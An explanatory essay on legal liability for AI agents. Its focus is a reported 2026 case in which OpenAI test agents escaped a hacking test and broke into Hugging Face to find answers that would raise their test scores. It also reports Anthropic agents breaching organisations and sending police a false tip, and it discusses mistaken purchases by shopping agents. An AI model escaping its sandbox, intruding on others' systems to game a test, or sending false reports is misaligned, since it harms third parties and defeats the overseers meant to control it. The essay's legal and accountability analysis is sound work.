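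Even with the attribution rule, a court would have to decide who "used" an agent that one company hosts and another directs, what the contract required, and whether anyone breached it. The rule covers only dealings between the parties to a contract, so it would not help a stranger whose computers the agent broke into.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is broader in that respect. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its main provision, which says defendants cannot use as a defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

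AB 316 removes a defense without creating a new ground for liability. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. The makers of the household robot described by the Law Commission could not defend themselves in a California court by saying that the robot had acted by itself, but they could still argue that they had taken every reasonable precaution.

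### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had instructed them to do this. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a legal complaint that draws on OpenAI's own account. About 700 agents took part, looking for data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI had run the tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking.

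Exactly when OpenAI knew is important for nearly every legal claim. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline pieced together from the company's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet without permission, but does not stop the test |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
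| 5 July | A second alert reveals a serious breach of an internal system |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after partial fixes |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds a last copy still running |

OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it ended. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. But OpenAI had seen agents breaking the rules of the test more than six weeks before the attack began. A court will have to decide whether liability depends on knowledge of the attack or on the earlier knowledge of the rule-breaking.

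According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached the systems of three organisations, also during security tests. In October the company revealed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither had much effect, because the visa forms were incomplete and the police system marked the tip as spam. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that Anthropic informed the governments months afterwards, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and help repair any damage.

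### Investigations and two lawsuits

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in early August to keep all material about the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened inquiries. On 29 September, California served a subpoena and a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

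LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without permission. It does not ask for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the law needs ways to "tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

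California then filed its own suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. The state is seeking an injunction, repayment of money people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

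If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted every person the company misled. Even so, an injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

### Four ways to make OpenAI answer

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in July that the company would not sue for the time being. If it later sued, it would have to choose a legal basis, and each basis would require different evidence. Prosecutors would bring any criminal case.

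| Legal basis | What has to be proved about OpenAI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | A guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness | Nobody appears to have wanted the break-in |
| Negligence | It omitted a reasonable precaution against a foreseeable harm | Courts have no settled standard for testing AI agents |
| Employer-style liability | It is answerable for the agents' conduct as if they were staff | The law applies this rule to people |
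| Strict liability | Its activity caused the harm | No established rule clearly covers this activity |

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company can be liable under it when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), Calo says the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it was "substantially certain" of the crime and went ahead anyway.

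That is a demanding definition of recklessness. Criminal codes often treat near certainty as knowledge, and define recklessness as consciously ignoring a serious risk. Under that looser definition, the decision to resume testing on 7 July would look much worse for OpenAI, but it still would not satisfy a law that requires intentional access.

LASST faces a version of the same problem in its civil case. California's computer crime law requires OpenAI to have acted knowingly. AB 316 stops the company from using the agents' independence as a defence, but it does not establish that OpenAI knew. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which roughly means suspecting the truth and avoiding confirmation. Staff could have known that agents had broken into an internal system without knowing that they would attack another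 company. Internal messages might show that staff feared such an attack, but California complains that OpenAI has given it mostly public material and redacted documents.

Negligence is more promising because it does not require anyone to have known. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah told AFP that juries could use the existing standard of care in product design, and would ask whether OpenAI was careless or this was an unavoidable accident. The monitoring alerts make it hard to argue that the attack was unavoidable. Keeping the tests stopped after 5 July was an obvious precaution and would have prevented the attack, which began five days later, if stopping the tests had also stopped the agents.

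Hugging Face would also need to show a loss that negligence law recognises. According to Porcaro, the agents took fairly harmless data, the answers to a test of hacking ability. The main cost was probably the investigation and repairs. American courts often refuse to make a careless party compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Hacking laws cover such costs more readily, so a negligence claim might recover less money even though its standard of fault is easier to meet.

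Employer-style liability would avoid much of the argument about what OpenAI's managers knew. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston points out in AFP's article that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, the company would be liable. The law treats the same act by an AI agent differently, "at least for now". Tokson also doubts that courts are ready to treat software like a person in this respect.

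A court willing to try would have to decide whether the agents were doing their job. Employers are usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for those they commit purely for their own ends. The agents were trying to score well on a test that OpenAI had set them, so they resemble a salesperson who lies to meet a target more than one who steals for personal gain. It would be harder to decide what counts as the agent's own wrongdoing. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness or bad intentions, and a court would have to find an equivalent in software or decide the case without one.

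Strict liability would not require that either. Hugging Face would have to prove only that the test caused the break-in and its losses, which OpenAI's own disclosures largely establish. The claim would face the same obstacles as any attempt to treat advanced AI like dynamite, above all the courts' traditional focus on physical harm. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could remove these obstacles, since liability for accidents is mostly a matter of state law.

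### Why the second incident is easier to prove

Calo told AFP that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent but later defendants could not. He said proving that someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Under the Hand formula, leaving out a safeguard is careless if the safeguard costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a laboratory could prevent a break-in with a safeguard that costs $50,000 per test, and a break-in would cost other people $10 million. Before any agent has escaped from a test, the laboratory might reasonably estimate the chance of a break-in at one in 1,000. The expected loss is then $10,000, so leaving out the safeguard is not careless. After several escapes, one in 100 may be a more reasonable estimate. The expected loss is then $100,000, so the same omission is careless, even though the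 model and the test have not changed.

Every laboratory can read about the first incident, so none of them can then claim that a similar one was unforeseeable. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* similarly says that frequent incidents would make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

OpenAI probably cannot use the excuse even for July. LASST lists an attack by OpenAI's agents in May on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and California lists more incidents. But many of these came to light only after July, and incidents that nobody had noticed could not have served as a warning. The relevant incidents are those among the 80-plus losses of control that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before 10 July. The warnings inside the test are stronger evidence, because OpenAI's staff certainly saw them.

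A company that reads its logs carefully will know about more incidents, which will make it harder to deny that harm was foreseeable. This could tempt companies not to read their logs carefully. Courts can reduce the temptation by asking what a careful company would have found. A duty to report incidents, like the one the White House announced in October, also helps if someone enforces it.

### The argument over the word "rogue"

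Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals, loosened the rules for some tests and decided not to stop the agents. Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who begin by asking why a model behaved as it did risk "building the company's defense for it". They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards.

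California takes the same position. In a passage quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI refers to "misaligned model activity" and says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The critics are right that investigators should first ask who read the alert of 5 July and who approved the restart. Asking this doesn't require a theory of machine intention. OpenAI's reply also helps the critics more than OpenAI, because if every major laboratory has this problem, a careful one would have planned for it.

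Still, Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they describe what the agents did as only the result of human decisions. People decided to run the tests, but as far as anyone has reported, nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. A company that wants to prevent the next incident has to understand why the models went looking for the answers elsewhere, and "misaligned" is a reasonable word for that behavior. It is misleading as a reason not to pay damages, because a company's managers can be careless even when its model behaves unexpectedly.

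### How much harm to accept, and who pays for it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). Most people accept this about cars, but drivers still have to carry insurance, and accepting that some accidents will happen does not mean that the victims must bear the cost. Altman's point is an argument against banning AI and does not settle whether OpenAI or Hugging Face should pay for a break-in.

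Officials in Washington have mostly argued about that second question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", and the administration has presented lawsuits as an alternative to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) pairs this position with Weil's warning that existing law might hold nobody liable for an agent's actions, even if they would be crimes when committed by a person. If Weil is right, relying on lawsuits won't work without new legislation.

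Two proposals in Congress would make AI developers liable. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would have to pay if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. This standard is close to negligence, so a developer that had taken reasonable care could avoid paying. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Either proposal is compatible with Sam Altman's view that the world should accept some harm from AI, though Trahan's would make OpenAI pay for that harm.

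Other critics want punishment as well as compensation. Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, calls for criminal prosecutions of the companies and the people who run them, and expects the states to bring them. Several senators from both parties have also pushed for criminal liability, and would extend it to users of advanced AI (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Prison is a deterrent that a rich company can't treat as a cost of doing business. But drunk driving, Baker's comparison, is an offence that legislatures have already defined and drivers understand. Legislators would have to write an equivalent for AI testing, such as a crime of continuing a dangerous test after a specified kind of alert.

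Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI. The developer of a free model earns nothing from most of its users and can't switch off their copies, so it may be unable to prevent the harm those users cause or to pay for it. Kahn also thinks AI companies might move into their customers' businesses, which would make sense for a company that had to pay for its customers' mistakes and wanted more control over them.

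Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). A company that can't predict its liability can't easily insure against it, so even developers have some reason to want a clear rule.

### Personal agents that spend money

Many more people will ask an agent to book a hotel or renew an insurance policy than will ever have their systems hacked by an escaped model, and some of those agents will make mistakes. The losses are usually small, but they could fall on the user, the company that provides the agent, or the merchant.

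Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy a printer for under €200, and it orders four at €180 each. American law has long allowed software to make a binding contract without anyone reviewing the terms, and the UN model law would attribute the order to the user. The user would therefore owe the merchant €720.

Under an exception in the model law, the merchant can't rely on the order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the merchant knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Four printers might be for a small office, so the merchant probably had no reason to suspect a mistake. An order for 400 to a private flat would have given the merchant reason to suspect one.

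This exception is harder to apply when the merchant also uses software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two automated systems had made at roughly 250 times the market price. One side said the trades were an obvious mistake. The court asked what the programmer of the other side's system had known or believed when writing it, and held that the trades were binding. That approach suits software that follows fixed rules. But the developers of a general-purpose shopping agent would not have thought about printers specifically, so a court would probably have to ask what a reasonable merchant would have noticed.

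EU consumer law also lets people cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the user could send back three printers. But this right does not cover flights or hotel rooms for particular dates, which are among the things people are most likely to ask an agent to book.

Claiming the money back from the bank is less promising. Banks generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise. Under US rules on electronic transfers, though, a payment usually counts as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. It is unclear whether this rule covers an AI agent, since the agent is not a person, but a bank will argue that the customer authorised the agent's payments by giving it access.

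That leaves the provider, which may try to exclude the claim in its terms of service. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its agent. Terms can also limit how much a provider pays. If they capped its liability at a year's fees, a user paying €20 a month could recover at most €240, even if the agent had booked a €3,000 holiday in the wrong month. European courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers, but few people will go to court over a small loss.

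It would be better for the provider to bear the cost of most of these mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases a month and one in 1,000 is wrong, at an average cost of €80. The provider could cover all ten mistakes by charging eight cents more per purchase. Otherwise, each affected user loses €80 on average. The provider can also do the most to prevent mistakes, because it sees the agent's errors across all users and can, for example, have the agent ask before buying more than one of an item.

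Users would then have less reason to give careful instructions, and some would blame the agent for purchases they regretted. A rule could address this by making the user pay when the agent followed the instructions and the provider pay when it did not. An agent told to buy "a printer for under €200" has not followed the instructions if it buys four. "Find me somewhere nice for the weekend" is harder to judge, and the user who sends it should probably accept some risk of disappointment.

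The provider normally keeps the records of the instruction and of what the agent did, so it should not benefit if those records are missing. Merchants should bear the loss only when they ignored an obvious mistake or designed a page to trick agents into buying. Broader liability would give them reason to refuse all orders from agents.
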